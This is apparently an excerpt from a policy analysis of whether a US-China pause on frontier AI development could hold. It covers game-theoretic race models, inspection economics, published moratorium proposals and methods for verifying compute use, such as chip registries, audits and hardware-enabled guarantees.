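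Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might doubt the commitment. The first is a version of Powell's shifting-power problem. A penalty that deters a country today may no longer deter it once AI has made the country far stronger. For example, a penalty of 2 is enough if breaking the promise would bring a gain of 1, but not once the gain has grown to 20. An aggressive government could therefore keep its promise until it had the advantage and then break it. The second reason is that a government's goals can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may want more once domination seems achievable.

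Public promises don't help much with either problem. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seems to gain from it. Other states may be too weak to punish a breach if it gives the violator a decisive advantage.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. Their nearer-term options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities. Some of the more effective options depend on technology that does not exist yet. Even the simpler ones pose a verification problem, because a rival would have to confirm that the published rules applied to the models the military actually used.

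They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use it against them. A modest increase in confidence in that restraint might then be enough, and it might have to last only until the rival caught up. This argument is reasonable, but official American statements reduce the uncertainty it depends on. A president who says that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" is telling rivals that the advantage will be decisive.

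Restraint would also cover only part of what China stands to lose. Even after promising not to destroy China, the leading country could still use its advantage in trade, espionage and diplomacy. Restraint doesn't require a pause, so American officials might offer it instead of one. The promise would be easier to believe alongside a mutual pause, because the American advantage would have stopped growing while the two sides worked out the guarantees.

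### Pressure in place of payment

Goldstein and Salib draw a different conclusion from China's refusal to accept second place. They argue that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious target, since the United States already controls their export. In the bargaining model, a believable threat of tighter limits lowers China's disagreement payoff, so terms that Beijing would refuse today become better than no deal. If the threat works, the United States doesn't have to carry it out, so it also costs less than a payment.

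China can respond in kind. After Trump began a trade war in 2025, China retaliated so effectively that he backed down, according to GZERO Media. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has become less dependent on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions, just as its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). This record makes it unlikely that pressure would succeed quickly, though it could still succeed, since chips may matter more to China than tariffs did.

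Pressure could also backfire, because Beijing already suspects that safety talks are a way to hold China back. Threatening to hold China back unless it joins them would seem to confirm that suspicion. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma again, since Washington would still control the supply of chips after China complied and could still restrict it.

American policy made the dilemma worse in November 2026. The latest chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). As long as American officials refuse to negotiate over export controls, China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to a pause, so the controls hurt China without giving it a reason to pause. For the controls to work as a threat, Washington would have to say which ones it would lift in return for which limits on AI development, and make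 it hard for a later president to restore them.

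## Under what conditions would a pause between two AI powers hold?

If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training stronger models, the pause would hold only as long as each government preferred it to secretly resuming training. Researchers have studied this choice with simple mathematical games, which show what beliefs a pause depends on but can't predict what either government will do.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team can get ahead by skimping on safety, and the chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the share of precautions it skipped. More enmity between teams raises the danger, and more teams usually do too. If the teams are bitterly hostile, don't know anyone's capability, and can gain as much from cutting corners as from skill, the chance of disaster is 50%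 with two teams and 80% with five. If two such teams know each other's capability exactly, the chance is 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. The model assumes that teams cannot agree to stop and that a disaster is no worse for a team than a bitter rival's success.

### When each side would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop both restrictions. Two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every economically useful field, and pausing. Their choices depend on four variables:

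- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the follower.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares all the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, L, compares how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for each state with how good a safe win would be. If L is 3, it would be three times as bad.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.

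A state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win later, with no risk of catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys that measured different things. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

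The leader's choice when it expects the follower to pause shows where the thresholds come from. Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both pause, and P⁺ its higher chance if it races alone. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. By pausing, the leader expects

P + (1 − P)(1 − W)

By racing, it expects

P⁺(0.85 − 0.15L) + (1 − P⁺)(1 − W)

Pausing is at least as good when

0.15P⁺(1 + L) ≥ W(P⁺ − P)

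The left side is the expected loss from catastrophe, which destroys the prize and also costs L. The right side is the value of the extra chance of winning. Solving for L gives the threshold

L ≥ W(P⁺ − P) / (0.15P⁺) − 1

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Under these conditions, each state will pause alongside the other if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

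The follower has a threshold of the same form. Each state also has a higher threshold for pausing while the other races. The four thresholds produce four possible outcomes. The table shows the values of L that lead to each outcome in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
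|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The follower is harder to persuade than a leader that is well ahead. In the last row, the leader gains so little by racing that it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower has only a 5% chance if both pause but 18% if it races alone, so it races unless it greatly fears losing control. American officials usually worry about what China would do during an American pause. In this model, that worry is reasonable if China is far behind and not very afraid of the technology.

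A joint pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If uncertainty doubles in the first row, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the upper threshold from 8.9 to 2.2.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If a government put the risk of losing control at 1% instead of 15%, but still expected racing to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, it would pause only if losing control were about 38 times as bad as winning was good. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, and cite expert letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the new government safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what heads of government believe, as Trump's "hoax" remark shows.

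The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. The affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the 15% and the assumption that pausing carries no risk.

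### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a pause holds only if something makes cheating unprofitable. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other won't. A pause then requires only that each side be confident enough that the other will comply.

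Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their view, the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage seems to justify a race but also makes it extremely dangerous. Racing for such an advantage would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the technology, and damage to liberal democracy.

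Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same view in three steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise one payoff at a time. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one side | Starting point | After counting the risks of racing | After doubting the winner's advantage | After counting the gains from cooperation |
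|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision makes a mutual race worse but leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, because a country still does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. Under the second revision, it no longer does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate the others. Dominance might require a lead of many steps, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the leader got that far ahead. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might also lose control of it, in which case no government would win.

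The third revision is less convincing. It makes mutual restraint more valuable on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks, but the question is whether the two sides can cooperate well enough to do so.

Even in a trust dilemma, mutual restraint may be hard to reach. If the numbers in the last column are treated as real quantities, a side should hold back when it believes there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3, that threshold would rise to two in three.

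*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In this model, neither country can actually pause, because exactly one of them will build AGI and each chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report, by Root (2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation.

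The point where one game turns into the other is easiest to see in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy. Let V be the value of winning, D the harm if AI takes over, and q the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. A mutual pause counts as zero. Racing alone is then worse than a mutual pause when

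q > V / (V + D)

If a takeover would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once q exceeds 10%. If the two are equal in size, q has to exceed 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side. Fear of losing can stop a state from pausing alone, but it doesn't give the state a reason to cheat on a rival that really has paused.

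A commenter on the post objects that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death, so for him the gain from winning could be nearly as large as the loss from a takeover. The author replies that government decision-makers mostly don't take life extension into account.

These papers disagree more about the facts than about game theory, mainly about how dangerous it is for one state to race alone and how much that state could win. The two governments may also disagree about these facts. Even a government that sees a trust dilemma would be unwise to rely on goodwill alone, because its rival may see a prisoner's dilemma.

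### How long a frozen lead lasts

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the less hopeful assumption that the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, and asks whether inspection could still sustain a pause. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes improving its models.

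The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. If the follower's own research adds a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap, then a follower that starts G behind a halted leader catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

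In Gan's main example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower would need 12 months to close a six-month lead if the leader paused alone. The previous section's simpler estimate of six months applies if the follower keeps its full speed with no one to copy.

Those 12 months are the leader's response window if the follower cheats on the first day. The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats, because both sides keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so each side's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes after a year of honest pausing catches up in 8.6 months. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. This resembles the shift in power that Powell describes, except that the visible gap between the two sides' models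 hasn't changed.

### When inspection costs more than the pause is worth

As in the detection condition for earlier pauses, C is the payoff if both pause, T if one side cheats unanswered, and R if both race. S is new, the payoff to a side that goes on waiting while the other advances. Gan builds them from assumed values:

- Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the two sides would share equally in an open race.
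- The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.
- Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

The payoffs are then

C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without inspection, each side does better by racing, and both end up with 1.0.

Now suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other side restarts and both get R. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

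m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must therefore be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

Each side also has to agree to pay for the inspections, which cost it 27m. It gains C − R, or 1.5, from replacing the race with a pause, so it will consent only if

m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 0.056

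The two limits meet when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of inspecting enough to deter cheating would exceed the value of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Inspection rate needed (m) | Payoff from pausing after paying for inspection | Better than the race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
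| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that the two sides can't sustain the agreement, even though neither has cheated and the leader's models are as far ahead as on the first day.

A government can deter a rival that weighs costs and benefits and still not be safe from it. At the minimum inspection rate, a cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time. Even if both sides spent their whole gain from the pause on inspections, the chance of catching a cheat in time would be only 49% at the start. A government that feared for its survival would probably want much better odds, but in this example the two sides would not both be willing to spend enough on inspections to provide them.

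### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last date on which the pause can hold under other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the game covers |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never starts |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
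| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower relies on copying for 41% of its early progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never starts |

Cheaper inspection has the largest effect. It extends the pause by more than a year and can decide whether one starts at all.

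Matched safety research helps a pause hold by making it more valuable. The follower would otherwise learn about safety at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching the leader's research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32%. Applying that cut to the 10% chance of catastrophe assumed in the game raises the value of the pause, C, from 2.5 to 2.6, which weakens the temptation to cheat and lets both sides pay for more inspection. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspection by less than 27%.

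The last two rows of the table count against a pause between near equals. A follower that does most of its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up, and its research speeds up as its compute grows. With as much compute as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example, which is more than the two sides would pay for. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could start.

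Rivals with equal models and equal compute have no gap to close, so whether a pause holds depends on how large a secret lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could start, but if it took 12 months, the pause could hold until month 12.4.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas seem to give the opposite result, since evenly matched states need less fear of catastrophe to sustain a joint pause than states with a moderate gap between them. But neither side in their model can cheat secretly. Evenly matched states may therefore be more willing to pause but less able to protect themselves if the other side breaks its word. Both effects would apply if China caught up before any deal, as it wishes to.

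A pause would last longer if it also covered new chips. If neither side's research capacity grew, then at month 24 the follower would still need 12 months to catch up. In practice, that time would probably shrink somewhat, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which might slow progress for a while but couldn't stop improvements in algorithms and hardware.

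### When the race is too dangerous to restart

In the main example, the threat to restart after discovering a breach is credible because restarting is worth 1.0 (R) and waiting is worth only 0.6 (S).

In the scenario behind Gan's other figures, however, the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 80% rather than 40%. With only a 20% chance of survival, the share of control a side could recover by restarting is worth just 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the extra development alone would reduce its payoff by 0.6. A side that discovered cheating would therefore rather keep waiting. Its rival would know this, so no amount of inspection could deter a breakout.

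Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. The agreement therefore isn't self-enforcing in its first six months, when the two governments would have the least experience of each other's compliance. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately. But the pause is then worth so little that, at the baseline price of inspection, it can hold only until month 0.1.

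Roussel and colleagues find that greater danger makes a pause easier, because states that are frightened enough don't want to race at all. Gan assumes that each state would still want to race alone. By the payoff formula, that stops being true in the main example if a lone racer's risk of catastrophe rises from 20% to 34%. T then falls to 2.5, the same as C, and above that risk neither side would gain by cheating. Danger therefore helps a pause if it threatens a state that races alone, but it can weaken the only punishment available if it comes mainly from two states racing each other.

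### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and changing them can move the date a long way. Doubling the value of control brings the date forward from month 18.9 to about month 11, because winning alone becomes more tempting. But multiplying it by eight delays the date to about month 28, because both sides gain so much from cooperating that far more inspection is worthwhile to them. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any particular month, since it follows from growing compute and doesn't depend on what governments want.

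The window matters only if overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Suppose the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months. The follower would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would restart with much faster research and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40. If only reaching that point first mattered, the leader could safely ignore the cheating. The cheating threatens the agreement only if the follower's temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks or weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt about decisive advantage, and if they are right, a pause is easier to keep than Gan's dates suggest.

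The benefit of pausing is uncertain too. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% under a race to 7%, provided the first country to finish developing its AI somehow ends the danger from the other's. If the second country instead continues until it finishes too, the same pause cuts the chance from 99% to 79%. Governments that expected the second result would have much less reason to pay for inspections.

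The cost of inspection covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the loss of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Suppose each side loses 0.5, a third of its gain from pausing, by exposing secrets to inspectors. Each would then pay for less inspection, the critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call for methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

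Even when all the conditions hold, a mutual race remains a stable outcome. Each government could accept the inspections and still resume in secret because it expected the other to. Inspection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but it can't make either side trust the other. Meeting the conditions therefore makes a pause possible, but not necessarily likely.

All these results about pausing concern two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain, in line with Armstrong and colleagues' earlier results. If a third country as capable as Gan's follower stayed out of the agreement and kept building, it would overtake the paused leader in about 12 months without violating the agreement. The two powers would have to bring that country into the pause, limit its supply of chips, or plan to restart before it caught up.

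## Do the proposed AI moratoria meet these conditions?

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and AI executives have proposed several ways to stop or slow frontier AI. A government or company asked to join one would want to know what it must stop, when it could resume, how it could tell whether its rivals had stopped, and what it would get in return. The table compares six of the best-known proposals on these points.

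| Proposal | What stops | Who must comply | How long, and what permits a restart | Means of checking | What those who stop get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause (March 2023) | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All developers | At least six months, while experts write shared safety rules | "Verifiable", but no method | Nothing |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | None | Nothing |
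| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement (November 2025) | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Tracking chips and checking their use | Continued access to current, safe AI |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A (2026) | Frontier development, once AI matches top human experts | The United States and China | From 2035 to 2040 | Declared compute, chip counts, audited data centres, open research | The other country's equal restraint |
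| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No terms yet | Asks governments to help develop the tools | Nothing |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) and its second part (November) | Use of a new model to improve its successors, and work on very capable models that lack safeguards | American developers at or near the frontier | 60–90 days or longer for the first; until safeguards exist for the second | Audits and evaluators inside companies | A rule that also binds American competitors |

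### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the 2023 letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if developers did not stop quickly.

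No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. The terms gave developers little reason to comply. Since OpenAI had the most capable model, a limit at GPT-4's level would have held back the leader while everyone else caught up. The letter's six-month pause would also have delayed new models by less than six months, because compute keeps growing during a pause. If compute doubles every year, a model that needs six months of training would arrive only about four months late.

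The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence is much more ambitious. Its signatories, who numbered over 50,000 when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the ban would not reduce developers' current income. But no company labels a training run as an attempt at superintelligence. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met, so a developer could reasonably treat it as permanent.

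In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an openly permanent ban rather than a pause, so the question of a restart does not arise. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that his bill would also create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

### Two plans for Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Scale is defined by the number of calculations a training run uses, which inspectors can estimate from the chips used and how long they run. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not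 trust each other.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence but let development continue until 2035, when they pause it for five years. Each side declares its compute, trains models only in audited clusters and opens its research to the other.

The six years between the agreement and the pause would give the two governments time to build and test an inspection system, something the negotiators of 1958 never had. But both sides would also have far more capable models when the pause began. A lead might by then be worth much more than it is today, which would make cheating more tempting. The pause would also last five years, more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example could hold.

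### Slowing down instead of stopping

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

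This was a request for preparation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. The test moratorium supports his argument, since the three governments stopped testing first and never agreed on inspection afterwards.

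Amodei went further in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for placing outside evaluators in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he described the aim as slowing progress "enough for safety to keep up".

A second part followed on 30 November, with five principles for American law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes several of them. Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. A longer Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, covers the limits on development. For about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much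 stronger new model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait. The law would also either limit the compute used to improve AI or, as Amodei prefers, forbid companies from training and deploying models above a set capability without matching safeguards.

He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It restrains rapid self-improvement while leaving ordinary development largely alone. Suppose AI systems become good enough at research for a company to develop a new generation of models in a month, but only with the newest model's help. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to about four months, so the company could produce three a year instead of twelve. If a generation takes a year to develop, mostly by human effort, the wait has little effect.

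Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If each generation took a month to develop, a 14-day wait between generations would still allow about eight a year.

Other proposals put the duty on companies or assessors. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, according to a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Antitrust law makes such an agreement risky unless a government requires it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project prefers a legal ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors, and gives a limit of 1% existential risk per month as an example. A company at that limit would run a cumulative risk of about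 11% over a year and 45% over five. The project concedes that the scheme would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out well.

### Restart rules and substitutes

Plan A has the clearest restart rule, because both sides know the date in advance. But reaching that date does not guarantee that resuming will be safe.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme from the research centre GovAI, instead ties the restart to safety thresholds. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only once they reach the thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This shared pause answers Anthropic's complaint that the careful company falls behind, though a weaker competitor might be tempted to let a model fail to halt the leader.

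Amodei's waiting period would last for a fixed minimum time, and a regulator could extend it. His capability limit would end for a given model when the company had adequate safeguards, so the developer could bring the restart closer. The pauses in the draft agreement and the Statement on Superintelligence also depend on a judgement about safety, but for a whole technology rather than a single model. Such a condition can feel indefinite to the party that has stopped, as with the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

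None of the open letters offers a substitute. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to existing AI applications, which replaces part of what stronger models would provide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites two precedents for going further, the IAEA's help to its members with peaceful nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' support for peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could likewise share safe applications with countries that joined.

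Shared applications, like the reactor fuel offered to Iran, would add little to a country's bargaining power or to its protection if the deal collapsed, and China cares about both. Amodei's package would make China's position worse, because he also wants to block chip sales to it. American companies would benefit from his law because it would also bind their domestic competitors, but nobody has offered China a comparable benefit.

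### Counting chips and auditing records

A promise not to build superintelligence is too vague for an inspector to check, but it is much easier to check a promise that no data centre on a list ran a training job above a set size last month. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how governments could turn general goals into concrete claims of this kind. They discuss verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. They warn that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment.

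The simplest method is for each government to list its chips and data centres, and for inspectors to check the list against factory records and what they find on site. Large data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were between the wars. A chip count shows relatively little about how a country builds its models, but it does show where its compute is and how much it has, which could help a rival plan an attack or a blockade. Inspectors would miss chips left off the list, and they would not learn what the listed chips were doing.

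Audits of data centres and training records address that second gap. Companies already keep records of which jobs run on which machines. The United Nations (2025) suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly with cryptography, and notes that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. A company could give inspectors a mathematical fingerprint of each day's records, which would no longer match if the company later altered them. But a company could still record a training run as customer service from the start, and a secret site would produce no records.

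A full record would also expose a developer's methods, its data and perhaps its customers. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing companies or states to reveal their secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, likewise favours tools that check a narrow claim while the model's weights and data stay private. If such tools work and governments trust them, they would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control.

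### People inside the companies

Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Under Amodei's proposal, independent evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. The evaluators could ask why a team had changed its plans, notice unexplained chip use, and follow small experiments that a count of large training runs would miss.

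These evaluators would also see almost everything a rival would want to steal. That may be tolerable when an American company admits American evaluators, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratory with the same access as an employee. The proposal could therefore make a domestic rule credible, but China would still have only the American evaluators' word that companies were following it. The IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China, so outside inspection there is possible, but those inspectors do not observe weapons research.

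Evaluators would also miss any project that the company or its government kept in another building. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which the United Nations lists among its methods, could help uncover such a project. This protection would probably help less where an employee feared being treated as a traitor.

### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose building verification into AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor that could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done or would do, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. Depending on the type of agreement, the second processors would either only report or enforce rules by blocking the chips from doing forbidden work.

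In principle this reveals less than a human visit, because the processor can confirm compliance without passing on the model. But the processor is hard to trust, because the country that designs it might build in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

They suggest that two rival blocs could each design and make a processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs disagreed. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. They reject having each bloc make the other's processors, since a deliberate flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

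Production needs checking too. In one of their examples, testers examine a random one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker has compromised n devices and testers sample a fraction p, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised devices, that chance is 63%. With 100 it is under 10%, and with one it is 0.1%. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping a large secret cluster than a small breach. It suits a ban on frontier training, which needs many chips, but not a rule against stealing models, since Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to extract one. They would add other protections, including cameras and foreign staff in the factories and random allocation of devices to customers.

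Existing chips are a larger problem for a near-term pause. They lack these processors, and an owner could put them in a warehouse before registration began. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and every new chip carries the guarantee, older chips will make up about one-sixteenth of the total after two years. That sixteenth would still equal all the compute the world has today, enough to train today's best models. Aarne and Petrie would register and track the older chips that matter for AI. They think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt.

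### Can monitoring alone keep a pause stable?

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement that only detects violations, without chips that block them, may be more stable than it looks, because the other parties can respond to a breach at once.

The earlier formula for a violator's lead shows why this is plausible. If chips report a forbidden training run within a day and both sides have kept similar chips and staff, the lead is little more than the time the other side takes to decide on a response. A government that took a month to decide would give the violator a lead of about a month, compared with nearly eight months in 1961–62. But hardware enforcement could be more dangerous if one government found a way around it while the other's chips were still locked.

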